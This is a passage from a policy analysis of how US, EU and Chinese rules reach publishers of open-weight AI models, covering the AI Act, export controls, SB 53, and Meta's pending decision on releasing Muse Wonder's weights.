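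Intellectual property and trade policy could still produce the kind of ban critics fear. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to de facto restrictions even on models developed independently.

### Publishers beyond the reach of the law

Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026. Chinese companies built seven of the eight, according to Mozilla.

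American states have little practical power over these companies. The EU can restrict a model on its market, but that matters much less to a company that simply puts a file online than to one with European customers. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it may have fully complied with the AI Act, decided that the systemic-risk duties didn't apply, or ignored the Act. The release would look the same from outside in each case, so it is weak evidence about whether a developer can meet the duties. The few releases by Meta, Amazon, Mistral and other companies that enforcement could hurt are much stronger evidence.

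The US government has other tools, but they work indirectly. The Entity List, which officials threatened to use in July, names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled technology without a licence. If Moonshot were listed, it could lose access to chips and software, but copies of K3 would keep working. Ordinary export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they can't keep a Chinese model out.

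Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and thinks it is unlikely to keep allowing the release of powerful hacking tools whose safeguards are easily removed. Such controls would affect the world's best open-weight models more than any law yet enacted in California or the EU. They would also leave American and European publishers as the main source of new weights, so the laws that bind those publishers would matter far more than they do now.

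### Duties that nobody has tried

SB 53 lets a developer disclose a risk and publish the weights anyway, so the release of a model even far above the law's threshold would be weak evidence of how a duty to prevent harm would affect open-weight releases. The stricter American rules, such as SB 1047 and New York's bar on risky releases, never took effect, and courts have given publishers of weights little guidance about negligence.

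The AI Act comes closer, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks. But the AI Office has been able to enforce that duty for only four months, and companies may not yet know how strictly it will interpret the rules. An order to keep a model's weights private, or a clear decision to accept their release, would be stronger evidence than the whole table.

Muse Wonder would make a good test because Meta has the model, has European customers, and says it wants to keep offering strong open alternatives. If Meta publishes the weights in 2027, it will have to explain in its safety report why the risk is acceptable once anyone can modify them. If it doesn't, "security and performance" is too brief an explanation to show whether the AI Act influenced the decision.
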